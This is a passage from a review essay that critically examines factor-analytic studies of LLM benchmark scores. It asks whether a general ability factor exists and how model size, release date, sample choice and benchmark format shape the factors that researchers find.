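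### A general factor and a failed human scheme

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) used a far larger sample: 591 models, left after they removed near-duplicates from 3,862 on a leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. They started from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities and assigned three tests each to fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), specialised knowledge, reading and writing, and quantitative knowledge, with a general factor above all four.

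The scheme failed because, for two of the four abilities, the best-fitting solution had a negative variance, which is impossible. Ilić and Gignac then looked for a structure in the data. Parallel analysis suggested a single factor, but a one-factor model fitted poorly. A two-factor model fitted only slightly better, and its factors correlated at 0.78. The model they finally accepted had a general factor for all 12 tests and a smaller factor for the knowledge and reading tests. It also allowed three pairs of tests to share variance that the factors didn't explain. It fitted well on most indices (the CFI was 0.984), and the general factor accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variance. However, they had adjusted the model to the same data they used to judge its fit, so the good fit was partly guaranteed.

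The human scheme might have failed because of how the researchers sorted the tests, so its failure isn't clear evidence for the opacity explanation. They counted HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short scene, as a test of fluid reasoning. It correlated at only 0.45 and 0.58 with the other two fluid reasoning tests, which were both mathematical, and at 0.95 with a reading test. Burnell and colleagues had labelled HellaSwag as a test of domain knowledge. When experts can't agree on what a benchmark measures, a poor fit between benchmarks and human abilities is weak evidence about LLMs, and this ambiguity fits the vagueness explanation at least as well as the opacity explanation.

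The merging of knowledge and reading also has a human parallel. Ilić and Gignac cite a study of 6,701 schoolchildren in which the two abilities correlated at 0.91.

The average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people on a wide range of mental tests. Part of the difference comes from measurement, because several of the LLM tests had hundreds or thousands of questions, so chance affected the scores less. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. The tests also covered a narrow range. Nine of the 12 took their questions from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and the three knowledge tests correlated with one another at 0.98 or more. Even for verbal tests alone, the human figure is only 0.55 to 0.60, so some of the difference may be real. Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" and left open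 whether it reflected intelligence or just learned expertise.

### Eight factors from 44 benchmarks

Maimon and colleagues used a much wider range of benchmarks and kept eight factors. Their analysis covered 60 models from 24 families and 44 benchmarks. Models classify or choose among options in 25 of the benchmarks and write text in the other 19.

| Factor name | Leading benchmarks, with loadings where available |
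|---|---|
| General language understanding | Two paraphrase-detection tests (0.86 and 0.85) |
| Fine-grained entailment and token bias | Two tests of whether one text supports another (0.92 and 0.89) |
| Document reading, retrieval and summarisation | CoQA, questions in conversation (0.88); XSum, news summaries (0.86) |
| Truthful instruction generation | TruthfulQA |
| Specialised domain knowledge | BoolQ, yes/no questions (0.84); MedQA, medical exams (0.80) |
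| Social and ethical judgement | CivilComments, toxic comments (0.38); MMLU (0.33) |
| Faithful summarisation and quantitative precision | SQuALITY, story summaries (0.78); MATH (0.49) |
| Graduate-level scientific and legal reasoning | GPQA (0.68); a synthetic reasoning test (0.42) |

Some of these factors are much better supported than others. The highest loading of any benchmark on "social and ethical judgement" is 0.38, which means the factor accounts for about 14 per cent of that benchmark's variance. The benchmark with the next highest loading is a general knowledge exam.

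The format of the answers may also explain some of the structure. The paper's main text concludes that the factors follow shared demands rather than surface features such as format. But its appendix reports that benchmarks with high loadings usually cluster by format, with classification tasks on three of the factors and writing tasks on three others. Scoring also differed between the two kinds of task, because another LLM, DeepSeek-R1, graded the written answers. When test scores correlate because of a shared format or scoring rule rather than a shared ability, psychologists call it a method effect. If DeepSeek-R1 gave higher grades to certain writing styles, models with those styles would score well on many writing tasks at once.

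Maimon and colleagues tested the stability of their eight factors by removing models and benchmarks. When they removed a random 30 per cent of the models, every factor reappeared, turned by less than 14 degrees. Removing any one benchmark turned the factors by at most 2.4 degrees. This makes it unlikely that the factors are pure noise, although each reduced sample still shared most of its models with the original. They also tried keeping six, seven, nine or ten factors, and compared each result with the eight-factor solution. This shows how the results depend on the number of factors, but it can't show that eight is correct, because they used the eight-factor solution as the standard.

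Factors estimated from 48 earlier models described 12 newer ones less well, with an error of 0.32 to 0.42 instead of 0.10. Maimon and colleagues concluded that newer models mostly change position within the same structure, but the larger error could equally mean that the structure had begun to change.

As an outside check, the researchers compared their results with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. For the 13 models on both lists, the average of the eight factor scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the Arena ratings, compared with about 0.86 for a plain average of the benchmark scores. The factors may still be useful for describing a model's strengths, but this check gives no reason to think they reflect what users value better than the raw scores do.

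### Why the number of factors varies

At the other extreme, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* found a single factor that accounted for 75 per cent of the variance across ten benchmarks. The benchmarks covered science, coding, mathematics, long documents, following instructions and using tools. Their loadings ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, to 0.94 for GPQA.

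| Study | Models | Benchmarks or tasks | How the researchers chose the number | Factors kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Hull method | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Parallel analysis, then fit | 1 general and 1 smaller |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and a variance threshold | 8 |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 |

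Most rules for choosing the number of factors start from eigenvalues, which measure how much variance each component captures. One unit is the variance of one benchmark, so the eigenvalues for ten benchmarks add up to ten. The common rules are:

- Kaiser's rule: keep every component with an eigenvalue above 1, since a smaller one captures less than a single benchmark does.
- Scree plot: plot the eigenvalues from largest to smallest and keep those that come before the curve flattens out.
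- Parallel analysis: keep a component only if its eigenvalue is larger than the matching one in random data.
- Hull method: choose the number that gives the best balance between a close fit and a simple model.

Kaiser's rule, which keeps factors with eigenvalues above 1, keeps too many when there are few models for each benchmark. For a table of random scores for 60 models on 44 benchmarks, random matrix theory predicts about 18 eigenvalues above 1, the largest of them above 3. Passing Kaiser's rule is therefore weak evidence that the smaller factors Maimon and colleagues found aren't noise. The calculation doesn't show that they are noise, because real benchmarks share a strong first factor, which leaves less variance for noise, and Maimon and colleagues also required their factors to explain 85 per cent of the variance in total.

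Parallel analysis can also err in the other direction, by missing real factors. Krakauer applied it to the 19 models and five benchmarks described earlier. The first component had an eigenvalue of 4.5 out of a total of 5, which left about 0.5 for all the others combined. The second component needed at least 1.48 to pass, so no second factor could have passed. This happens because the rule compares the second component with data that have no factors, even though the first factor has already accounted for most of the variance in the real data. The same problem affects the study of 156 models. Its first factor left about 2.5 units for the other nine components combined, and a second factor would have needed roughly half of that to pass.

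Kaiser's rule and parallel analysis can disagree on the same data. When Krakauer analysed six benchmarks and nine models, the second eigenvalue was 1.49. Kaiser's rule would keep that component, but parallel analysis would reject it because the threshold was 1.92. Parallel analysis can still leave more than one factor, as when Kearns used it on another leaderboard and kept five.

A single dataset can support both a one-factor and a three-factor description. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports that one factor explains almost 70 per cent of the variance in a collection called WILD, and describes this as consistent with one general ability. Parallel analysis of the same data supported up to three components, so the paper uses three. Two dimensions, or more than three, sometimes predicted scores better. There may be no single correct number, because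 the number of factors that can be distinguished from noise need not be the number that best predicts new scores.

### What the choice of benchmarks decides

A factor can appear only if several benchmarks share it. In the study of 156 models, only one benchmark tested competition mathematics and only one tested following instructions. If LLMs had a separate ability for following instructions, the analysis could not have distinguished it from the quirks of that one test. The single factor covers only what the ten benchmarks have in common.

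The language modelling factor illustrates the opposite case. Burnell and colleagues found it because HELM contained several tests of next-word prediction. One of the four benchmarks on that factor was BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one. Maimon and colleagues also included BLiMP, but without the other three it ended up alongside tests of entailment and social bias. Other benchmarks moved too:

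| Benchmark | Factor in Burnell and colleagues | Factor in Maimon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | Reasoning | Specialised domain knowledge |
| BBQ (social bias) | Reasoning | Entailment and token bias |
| MMLU (exam questions) | Reasoning | Entailment and token bias |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | Comprehension | Specialised domain knowledge |
| BLiMP (grammar) | Language modelling | Entailment and token bias |

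Maimon and colleagues describe their domain knowledge factor as expert knowledge of fields such as medicine or law, but the school word problems in GSM8K require little of this. GSM8K has a loading of only 0.46 on that factor and 0.39 on the factor for summarising and precision, so neither name describes it well. The two studies used different models, prompts and scoring rules, and any of these could have moved a benchmark from one factor to another, so the table doesn't show that either study made a mistake. It does show that finding a benchmark under "reasoning" in one analysis is not enough to conclude that it measures reasoning.

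Burnell named the factors by comparing each one with a list of the main ability that each task seemed to require, and acknowledged that such interpretations are somewhat subjective. Maimon and colleagues refined names generated by two language models, and found that rewording the request led to the same interpretations. This suggests that the naming procedure is reliable, but a group of similar benchmarks can get the same name every time even if they share a format or a training dataset rather than an ability.

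### Did the general factor weaken?

Krakauer also divided the models by release date and analysed each period separately, using four benchmarks. The first component accounted for 92 per cent of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80 per cent among those from the following six months, and 64 per cent among later ones. Krakauer's interpretation is that companies at first all built ever larger models, which improved everything together, and then began to specialise, particularly when models such as OpenAI's o1 started to work through long chains of reasoning before answering.

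This explanation is plausible, but the last figure comes from only four models and the first from eight. In Krakauer's own test with shuffled scores, the first component reached 64 per cent by chance about one time in 20 with seven models and four unrelated benchmarks. With four models it would do so more often. The 64 per cent is therefore weak evidence for any general factor among the later models, and weaker evidence that the factor had declined. A comparison on five benchmarks, with seven models in each period, gives better evidence of a decline, from 92 to 77 per cent, though seven models is still very few.

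The factor could also weaken without any change in how abilities are related. Once most new models score near the top of an old benchmark, chance accounts for more of the small differences that remain between them, which lowers the correlations. When Krakauer added the models one at a time, without separating the periods, the first component's share of the variance on the four benchmarks stayed above 90 per cent throughout. Krakauer attributes this to the early models, whose low scores on every benchmark keep the correlations high.

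One model, DeepSeek V3, also strongly influenced which benchmarks counted most towards the general factor. On five benchmarks, the first component rotated by 6.4 degrees when the sample grew to include DeepSeek V3, and Krakauer interpreted this as a change in the meaning of general intelligence in LLMs. Removing DeepSeek V3 from the full sample rotated the component by 5.6 degrees, so most of the change may reflect a single unusual model.

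### A component that tracks a company

Epoch AI's analysis provides the clearest example of a pattern that makes little sense as a skill but has a simple explanation. It used scores from Epoch AI's index of general capability, which combines 39 benchmarks, and kept only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. Many scores were still missing, so it estimated each one from the five most similar models. The first principal component captured about half the variance. The benchmarks that contributed most to it all had positive weights of similar size, from 0.30 for GPQA to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics.

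The second component, which parallel analysis placed on the borderline of noise, is the one that the author's colleague recognised as Claude. These are its main weights:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Simulated office work | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
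| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting simple physics from pictures | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Understanding videos | −0.35 |

The benchmarks at the positive end involve agentic tasks, in which a model carries out a series of actions, but no obvious skill links vision and mathematics at the other end. The models at each end, Claude at the top and OpenAI at the bottom, explain the pattern better than the benchmarks do. The OpenAI models at the bottom included both GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, so the component was not another measure of overall strength.

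The author argues that these benchmarks group together because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and invested less in advanced mathematics. This explanation does not require Claude to work in a way we cannot understand, or the benchmarks to be badly defined. OSWorld, for example, is fairly explicit about what it tests. Someone who looked only at the component's weights might have named it "practical action versus perception" and built a theory of LLM cognition around it.

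Claude models may really have been better at operating computers than at research mathematics, so the pattern is not necessarily a statistical artefact. But it would probably be different in a sample with fewer Claude models, and it is evidence about differences between companies, not about which abilities depend on one another inside a model. The method for filling in missing scores may also have exaggerated the pattern. The models most similar to one version of Claude are often other versions of Claude, so the estimates would tend to make the family look more uniform.

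Checking which models score highest and lowest on a factor can also change how we interpret other studies. The reasoning factor in Burnell and colleagues mostly separates two OpenAI models from the rest. In Maimon and colleagues, some of the highest scorers on the document-reading factor are from the T0 family. The paper attributes their success partly to training on HotpotQA, MS MARCO, SQuAD and XSum, and benchmarks based on each of these datasets load heavily on the same factor. The factor could therefore partly reflect which models were trained on these datasets, not only a general skill at reading documents.

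### One ability or many investments

Epoch AI's author used the Claude component to consider why a single dimension captures so much of the variance. In the "deep" world described earlier, developers can only raise one general ability, and raising it improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes its own work to improve, and companies invest in all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things.

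AI research has produced both narrow and more general systems. AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early LLMs learned to predict text and soon outperformed specialised systems on many language tasks. The first component of benchmark scores would look about the same in either case.

The author considers the Claude component slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on agentic tasks did not also make its models exceptional at mathematics. Companies' heavy spending on specialised training data is stronger evidence, though the author notes that such training might still generalise widely. A mixture of the two worlds would also fit the results, with a common ability producing the large first component and each company's priorities producing smaller differences. In a contingent world, developers would have to pay separately for improvement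 in each area, with little help from generalisation.

One test would be to create a benchmark for something unusual, make sure that no model had seen it in training, and check whether its scores correlated with the general component. A high correlation would favour the deep world. But outsiders don't know what the training data contain, so they can't tell what is unusual for a given model. The author also suspects that benchmarks attract more attention when the best models do badly on them, which would bias any collection of unusual tests. Even a high correlation might not indicate a common ability if larger or newer models do better at everything, a possibility Kearns and Zhu have examined.

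## How much of the structure is model size or release date

If larger LLMs do better at nearly everything, the general factor may reflect little more than size. An LLM's size is its number of parameters, the values learned during training.

Suppose that the logarithm of size correlates at 0.7 with the scores on each of ten benchmarks, and that the benchmarks have nothing else in common. Then:

1. Any two benchmarks correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, because size affects both.
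2. All the correlations are equal and positive, so a single factor with a loading of 0.7 on every benchmark fits them perfectly.
3. An LLM's average score, which is the obvious estimate of its position on that factor, correlates with size at 0.95, because the quirks of ten benchmarks mostly cancel out.

An analyst who saw only the scores might call this factor general intelligence. To check, the analyst can predict each score from size and study the residuals, which are the differences between the actual and predicted scores. If two benchmarks correlate at r with each other and at a and b with size, their residuals correlate at:

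(r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

In the example, r and ab are both 0.49, so the residuals are uncorrelated and the factor disappears. If the two benchmarks had correlated at 0.64, their residuals would correlate at about 0.29, and they would have to share something besides size. So if the general factor is nothing but size, the residual correlations should be close to zero, and the factor should correlate almost perfectly with size.

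### Compute, data and model families

Computer scientists had found scaling laws before anyone ran a factor analysis on LLMs. These equations predict an LLM's performance from its size (number of parameters), amount of training data, or compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training). Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, connected these laws to the structure of benchmark scores. They applied principal component analysis to 77 LLMs from 21 families (sets of LLMs that one developer trained in a similar way at several sizes). The first component captured nearly 80 per cent of the variance in scores, and the first three about 97 per cent.

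Within each family, the first component rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute. The line accounted for more than 90 per cent of the variance (an R² above 0.9). This is less impressive than it sounds, because most families include only three to five sizes, and a line fits a few steadily rising points easily. In the equation that Ruan and colleagues propose, an LLM's abilities S depend on its compute C and its family f:

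S ≈ θ_f log C + ν_f

The slope θ_f and the starting level ν_f differ between families, so compute predicts which of two LLMs will do better within a family, but less reliably across families. *Sloth* (2024), a later scaling model, also starts from the observation that LLMs with similar compute can differ considerably in their benchmark scores.

Compute combines two quantities, parameters and training data, that affect different skills. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) separated them in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, using 285 LLMs and 12 benchmarks. They modelled each skill as a level shared by the whole model family, plus the effects of parameters and of training tokens (the words and word fragments an LLM reads in training). They chose one benchmark in advance to define each of four skills, so the names of the skills are assumptions rather than discoveries.

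| Skill and the benchmark that defines it | Effect of log parameters | Effect of log training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH) | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| Following instructions that a program can check (IFEval) | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Common sense (HellaSwag) | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| Logic and language puzzles (BIG-Bench Hard, or BBH) | 0.66 | 0.45 |

Mathematics scores depend more on the amount of training data, while common sense scores depend more on the number of parameters. Adjusting only for parameters will therefore leave much of the effect of training data in the scores, especially in mathematics.

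The smaller factors could also be by-products of how developers divide compute between model size and training data. If one company trains small LLMs on a great deal of text and another trains large LLMs on less, the first company's models will do relatively well at mathematics and the second's at common sense. Mathematics and common-sense benchmarks would then fall under different factors.

But parameter count and training data do not explain all of the correlation between skills. After Cai and colleagues accounted for both, a model family's level on BBH still correlated at more than 0.5 with its levels on mathematics and common sense. Some families are better at several skills than their size and amount of data would predict. Better data, a better architecture or better post-training could explain this. Post-training is a real possibility because the analysis treats the instruction-tuned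 version of an LLM as a separate family.

### Adjusting 4,395 LLMs for size

Kearns made the most direct attempt to separate ability from size, using 4,395 LLMs from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard that ranged from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. The models were scored on 19 multiple-choice tasks from the BBH benchmark. Scores on different tasks had an average correlation of 0.64. Two tasks that involve looking up the properties of listed objects correlated at 0.93, while a task about sports and a puzzle about who is lying correlated at 0.11.

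For each task, Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts an LLM's score from the logarithm of its size. Size accounted for between 12 and 52 per cent of the variance, depending on the task. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 for the raw scores to 0.48 for the residuals, and the largest eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, out of a total of 19. Parallel analysis supported five factors for the raw scores and six for the residuals, though the sixth was marginal.

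The formula above gives a rough estimate of how much of the correlation comes from size. If size accounted for 31 per cent of the variance in every task, controlling for it would reduce a raw correlation of 0.64 to (0.64 − 0.31) / (1 − 0.31) = 0.48, as observed. Size alone would then have produced an average correlation of 0.31, about half the raw figure.

The second prediction also fails. If size were the only thing that the 19 tasks shared, it would account for about 90 per cent of the variance in the general factor. Kearns found that it accounted for 47 per cent, and reports a figure of 25 per cent for Ilić and Gignac's general factor. Size contributes to the general factor but leaves at least half of its variance unexplained. The amount of training data, which Kearns did not include, could explain some of the rest.

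### What split the dominant factor

Kearns draws a stronger conclusion from a second analysis, which adds size to the factor model. Written in two parts, the new model is:

x = Lf + e

f = w log n + u

The first line is the ordinary factor model. In the second, n is the number of parameters in the LLM, w is a list of numbers that measure how strongly size affects each factor, and u is the part of the LLM's position that size does not predict. Kearns's more compact notation includes u in the error term. This model treats size as a cause of the abilities, which in turn affect the scores, whereas the residual analysis removes size from the factors.

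Kearns also transformed the scores, because an LLM's score on a task tends to follow an S-shaped curve as size increases. If c is the score expected from guessing, the transformed score is, apart from a rescaling for each task:

log((score − c) / (1 − score))

On a task with two options, c is 0.5. Improving from 75 to 77 per cent then adds 0.16 to the transformed score, while improving from 95 to 97 per cent adds 0.55. The transformation spreads out LLMs near the top and bottom of the scale, where raw scores bunch together.

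The ordinary factor model on raw scores produced one factor with 72 per cent of the common variance (the variance the factors account for). The new model, on transformed scores, produced three main factors with 41, 36 and 14 per cent. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was an illusion caused by model size, and suggests the same is true of Ilić and Gignac's general factor.

That comparison changes two things at once. Kearns also fitted a version with transformed scores and no information about size:

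| Scores | Size in the factor model | Shares of the largest factors |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | No | 72% and 16% |
| Transformed | No | 41%, 37% and 14% |
| Transformed | Yes | 41%, 36% and 14% |

The dominant factor had already split before size was added to the model, so the transformation seems to have caused the split that Kearns attributes to size. The choice of rotation may also have contributed.

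The new factors are also about as closely related to size as the old one. Size accounts for 38, 55 and 42 per cent of the variance in the three main new factors, compared with 47 per cent for the factor that Kearns dismissed as a stand-in for size. This is expected, since the new model allows size to influence every factor, but it means that a correlation with size cannot be a reason to reject the old factor and keep the new ones.

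Kearns also argues that the statistical model that includes size does better on AIC and BIC, two criteria that favour models under which the data are more likely and penalise extra parameters. This is good evidence that size helps to predict scores, but not that a general ability is absent, because size would help just as much if it worked by increasing a general ability.

The first of the three factors covers tasks such as counting objects and reading simple tables, the second covers sarcasm and humour, and the third covers tasks that require keeping track of many steps. These interpretations are plausible, but scores on each factor begin to rise at a larger model size than scores on the one before, which suggests that the factors may simply sort the tasks by difficulty. Easy tasks mostly separate weak LLMs from one another, and hard tasks mostly separate strong ones, so two tasks of similar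 difficulty can correlate more strongly than an easy task and a hard one, even if all the tasks depend on a single ability.

### Predicting a task from the others

Kearns also tested whether the new factors predict scores on a task that was not used to find them. For each of the 19 tasks, Kearns estimated every LLM's abilities from the other 18. Kearns then fitted the relationship between those abilities and scores on the held-out task, using only the LLMs in the bottom 80 per cent on that task, and used it to predict the scores of the top 20 per cent. The comparison method used principal components instead of the factors, as Ruan and colleagues had done.

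The average squared error was 1.156 with the factors and 1.473 with the components, and the factors did better on 12 of the 19 tasks. By Kearns's significance test, this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.637), but the test was rather insensitive because it treated the two sets of errors as unrelated samples even though they come from the same tasks. A test that compares the methods task by task gives a p-value of about 0.18, which is still weak evidence. One task, working out when someone was free during the day, accounts for about 70 per cent of the average improvement. Without it, the errors would be 0.89 and 0.99.

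Even if one method had clearly predicted better, the result would have been hard to interpret. The components came from raw scores and the factors from transformed scores, but both methods had to predict transformed scores. This may have given the factors an advantage unrelated to size or to the difference between factors and components.

A third method in the same test predicted scores from model size alone. Its average squared error was 3.561, about three times the error of predictions from the factors. An LLM's scores on 18 other tasks therefore contain a great deal of information about its score on the nineteenth that its number of parameters does not.

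### Release date in place of size

Developers of the strongest LLMs rarely publish parameter counts, so Zhu used release dates instead to study recent LLMs. The data came from the company Artificial Analysis's leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026, and covered 12 benchmarks and 421 configurations, each an LLM at one setting of reasoning effort. The main results depend on the 96 configurations that had a score on every benchmark.

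Four of the benchmarks were "economic", meaning that they imitate paid or practical work. GDPval contains professional tasks, Terminal-Bench v2.1 tests work at a computer's command line, and τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking test multi-step tasks with tools. Zhu wanted to know whether these four measure anything that the academic benchmarks miss, and fixed the hypotheses and thresholds before the analysis:

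| Hypothesis | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | Over 50% of common variance | 74.5%, supported |
| That factor follows release date | R² of at least 0.30 | 0.505, supported |
| Adjusting for date reduces its share | A fall of at least 15 points | 14.9 points, not supported |
| After adjustment, the economic benchmarks have their own factor | Parallel analysis keeps such a factor | It keeps only one factor, not supported |
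| Several factors predict economic scores better than one index | The interval for the gain excludes zero, and most of the four benchmarks improve | Gain of 0.037, supported |

To adjust for date, Zhu fitted a straight line predicting each benchmark's scores from release date, then reran the factor analysis on the residuals. The adjustment reduces the covariance between benchmarks i and j by bᵢbⱼ times the variance of release date, where bᵢ and bⱼ are the slopes of their lines. This removes only the pattern that improvement over time would produce.

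The first factor's share of common variance fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, missing the threshold by a tenth of a point. The miss matters little, because the 95 per cent interval for the fall runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points. The threshold was also somewhat arbitrary. Zhu based it on a misreading of Kearns, later acknowledged, in which adjusting for size lowered the dominant factor's share from 72 to 41 per cent.

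The size of the fall also depends on the sample. It was 24.1 points with one row for each LLM instead of one for each setting. Among 58 configurations with known training compute, it was 16.5 points when Zhu adjusted for date alone, but only 9.3 points when Zhu adjusted for both date and compute. Zhu suggests that the second fall was smaller because newer LLMs also tend to be larger, so date and compute overlap. Overlap alone cannot explain this, since adjusting for both must remove at least as much variance as adjusting for date alone. Adjusting for compute may have reduced the smaller factors more than the first one, which would raise the first factor's share.

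The first factor's share is a ratio, so it can understate the effect of release date. Before the adjustment, the squared loadings on the three factors added up to 7.79, 2.34 and 0.32. If date accounted for half of the first factor and none of the other two, the first factor would shrink to about 3.9 and its share would be 3.9 / (3.9 + 2.34 + 0.32), or 59 per cent. Zhu found almost exactly this share, so a fall of only 15 points is consistent with release date accounting for half of the dominant factor.

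Newer LLMs may do better for reasons other than greater ability. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) uses the phrase "training on the test task" for methods that use knowledge of how the LLM will be tested. For example, a developer might include many multiple-choice questions in the training data because popular benchmarks use that format. This is different from leaking the test questions, and the researchers do not consider it cheating. Newer LLMs seem to score higher on MMLU than older ones trained with the same compute. According to a summary from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the two groups follow the same scaling law after adjusting for training on the test task. Better preparation for tests in general could therefore explain some of the effect of release date on the general factor.

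### Do the economic benchmarks measure something separate?

After the adjustment for date, parallel analysis kept one factor, so the economic benchmarks had no factor of their own. Zhu then extracted three factors as an exploratory step, and all four economic benchmarks loaded most heavily on the same one, with loadings from 0.50 to 1.01. However, that factor does not match the label "economic" very well, because two other benchmarks also loaded on it. One, with a loading of 0.82, was a harder set of command-line tasks, which Zhu had classed as scientific coding, although the original plan had grouped it with the economic benchmarks. The other, with a loading of 0.69, tests broad knowledge and penalises wrong answers.

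The predictive test gave a different answer. It worked as follows:

1. Hide one benchmark and divide the 96 configurations into five groups.
2. In four of the groups, estimate three factors from the other 11 benchmarks, and learn how they relate to the hidden one.
3. Predict the hidden scores in the fifth group.
4. Repeat until every group has been the fifth, and compare the errors with those from a single index, the plain average of the other 11 benchmarks.

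The factors come only from the four training groups, so the fifth group cannot influence its own predictions. For the four economic benchmarks, the single index explained 77 per cent of the variance and the three factors explained 81 per cent. Using the three factors instead of the index lowered the average squared error by 0.037 (95 per cent interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where each benchmark has a variance of one. Predictions improved clearly for three of the four benchmarks, but the interval for τ²-Bench included zero.

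The result depends on the prediction method. Zhu used ridge regression, which adds up weighted inputs while keeping the weights small, and a similar linear method gave a gain of 0.036. Two methods based on decision trees, which repeatedly split the data into groups, gave losses of 0.23 and 0.18. The linear results are more credible because the tree methods made larger errors even with the single index and probably need more than 96 cases. But the plan did not specify a method, so the method was chosen after the data were seen.

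The gain also does not show that economic benchmarks share a special ability. The average gain on the eight other benchmarks was slightly larger, at 0.048. And when Zhu hid one economic benchmark, closely related benchmarks stayed in the data. The predictions for Terminal-Bench v2.1 could use scores from the harder Terminal-Bench tasks, and those for τ³-Banking could use scores from τ²-Bench. Any similarity in format or scoring would make the hidden scores easier to predict. Zhu notes that hiding all four economic benchmarks at once would have been a stricter test.

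In the same test, release date and scale alone explained 46 per cent of the variance in the economic benchmarks, while the average of the other benchmark scores explained 77 per cent. As in Kearns's data, LLMs differ in some general way that release date and scale do not capture.

The first factor on its own explained only 11 per cent, although it accounted for most of the common variance. Zhu mentions that the data did not determine the direction of this factor precisely. A factor can evidently account for most of what benchmarks share and still give poor estimates of how good each LLM is.

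### Why the structural and predictive tests disagree

Parallel analysis and the predictive test measure different things, and parallel analysis is much stricter. As in Krakauer's data, the first factor left little variance for a second, whose eigenvalue was only 0.91 when parallel analysis required at least 1.57.

The predictive test measures only whether extra dimensions reduce the prediction errors. If two LLMs have the same average score, but one is better at using tools and the other at recalling facts, a single index predicts the same GDPval score for both. If LLMs like the first usually do slightly better on GDPval, a second dimension that captures this contrast will improve the predictions, even if it accounts for little of the total variance. The test can detect such small improvements because it compares two predictions for the same LLM, so anything that makes an LLM hard to predict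 under both methods largely cancels out.

Zhu recommends that anyone who introduces a benchmark should run both tests:

1. Adjust all the benchmarks for release date, fit a factor model that allows correlated factors, and check whether the new benchmark separates from the general factor.
2. Hide the new benchmark and check whether several factors from the others predict it better than their average does, with an interval that excludes zero.

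If a benchmark passes both tests, Zhu would say that it adds a construct. If it passes only the second, as the economic benchmarks do, it shares something with other benchmarks beyond the general index, but not enough to form a factor. If it passes neither, it is another measure of the general progress of LLMs.

These interpretations are too generous to benchmarks that share an unusual answer format. Such benchmarks could form a factor and predict one another well, so they would pass both tests because of a method effect. The interpretations are too harsh on a benchmark of something entirely new, which would fail the second test because no other benchmark would contain the information needed to predict it. Zhu accepts that such a benchmark needs an outside criterion, such as performance in a real job. The protocol is a useful check for redundancy, but passing it does not show which construct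 a benchmark measures.

### The choice of LLMs can matter more than size

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, compared correlations before and after adjusting for size in two samples from the leaderboard that Kearns used. One was the full set of 4,576 LLMs. The other was a selection of 188 LLMs with public scores for each subtask, in which well-known LLMs were overrepresented. The clearest contrast involved MATH and MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems in the form of stories:

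| Sample | Correlation between MATH and MuSR | After adjusting for size |
|---|---|---|
| Full leaderboard | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 188 selected LLMs | −0.635 | −0.625 |

The adjusted figure for the full leaderboard comes from the 3,502 LLMs with known sizes. In the full set, all 15 pairs of benchmarks correlated positively both before and after the adjustment, so a positive manifold remained among LLMs of similar size. In the selected set, six of the 15 pairs had clearly negative correlations, and adjusting for size made four of them more negative. For example, the correlation between GPQA and IFEval went from −0.27 to −0.57.

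Differences in model size explain little of the reversal, although Sha and Zhao attribute it largely to a different mix of sizes in the two samples. The two MATH–MuSR correlations are 1.14 apart before the adjustment and still 0.95 apart afterwards. Selection and styles of training, which Sha and Zhao also mention, seem more likely explanations. If LLMs become well known by being very good at either mathematics or story problems, a list of well-known LLMs will leave out most of those that are poor at both. The two abilities can then correlate negatively on the list even though they correlate positively among LLMs in general.

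Some correlations between benchmarks depend much less on which LLMs are sampled. BBH and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, correlated at 0.96 overall and at 0.88 to 0.97 in seven subgroups, which included particular model families and size ranges. The difference between large and small LLMs therefore can't be the only reason the two benchmarks correlate.

The structure also varies with how strong the LLMs are. Sha and Zhao measure this with "effective dimensionality", which equals 1 if a single component captures all the variance and k if k components capture equal amounts:

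effective dimensionality = (sum of eigenvalues)² / (sum of squared eigenvalues)

They ranked the 4,576 LLMs by overall score and calculated this number for overlapping groups of 500. It was 2.65 among the weakest, fell to 1.40 in the upper middle, and rose again to 2.52 among the strongest. The initial fall remained when they gave every benchmark the same variance within each group, so scores bunching near a limit don't fully explain it. They suggest that developers of the strongest LLMs had different priorities, such as reasoning, knowledge or following instructions. A researcher who studied only the upper middle of this leaderboard would find a much stronger general factor than one who studied only the top.

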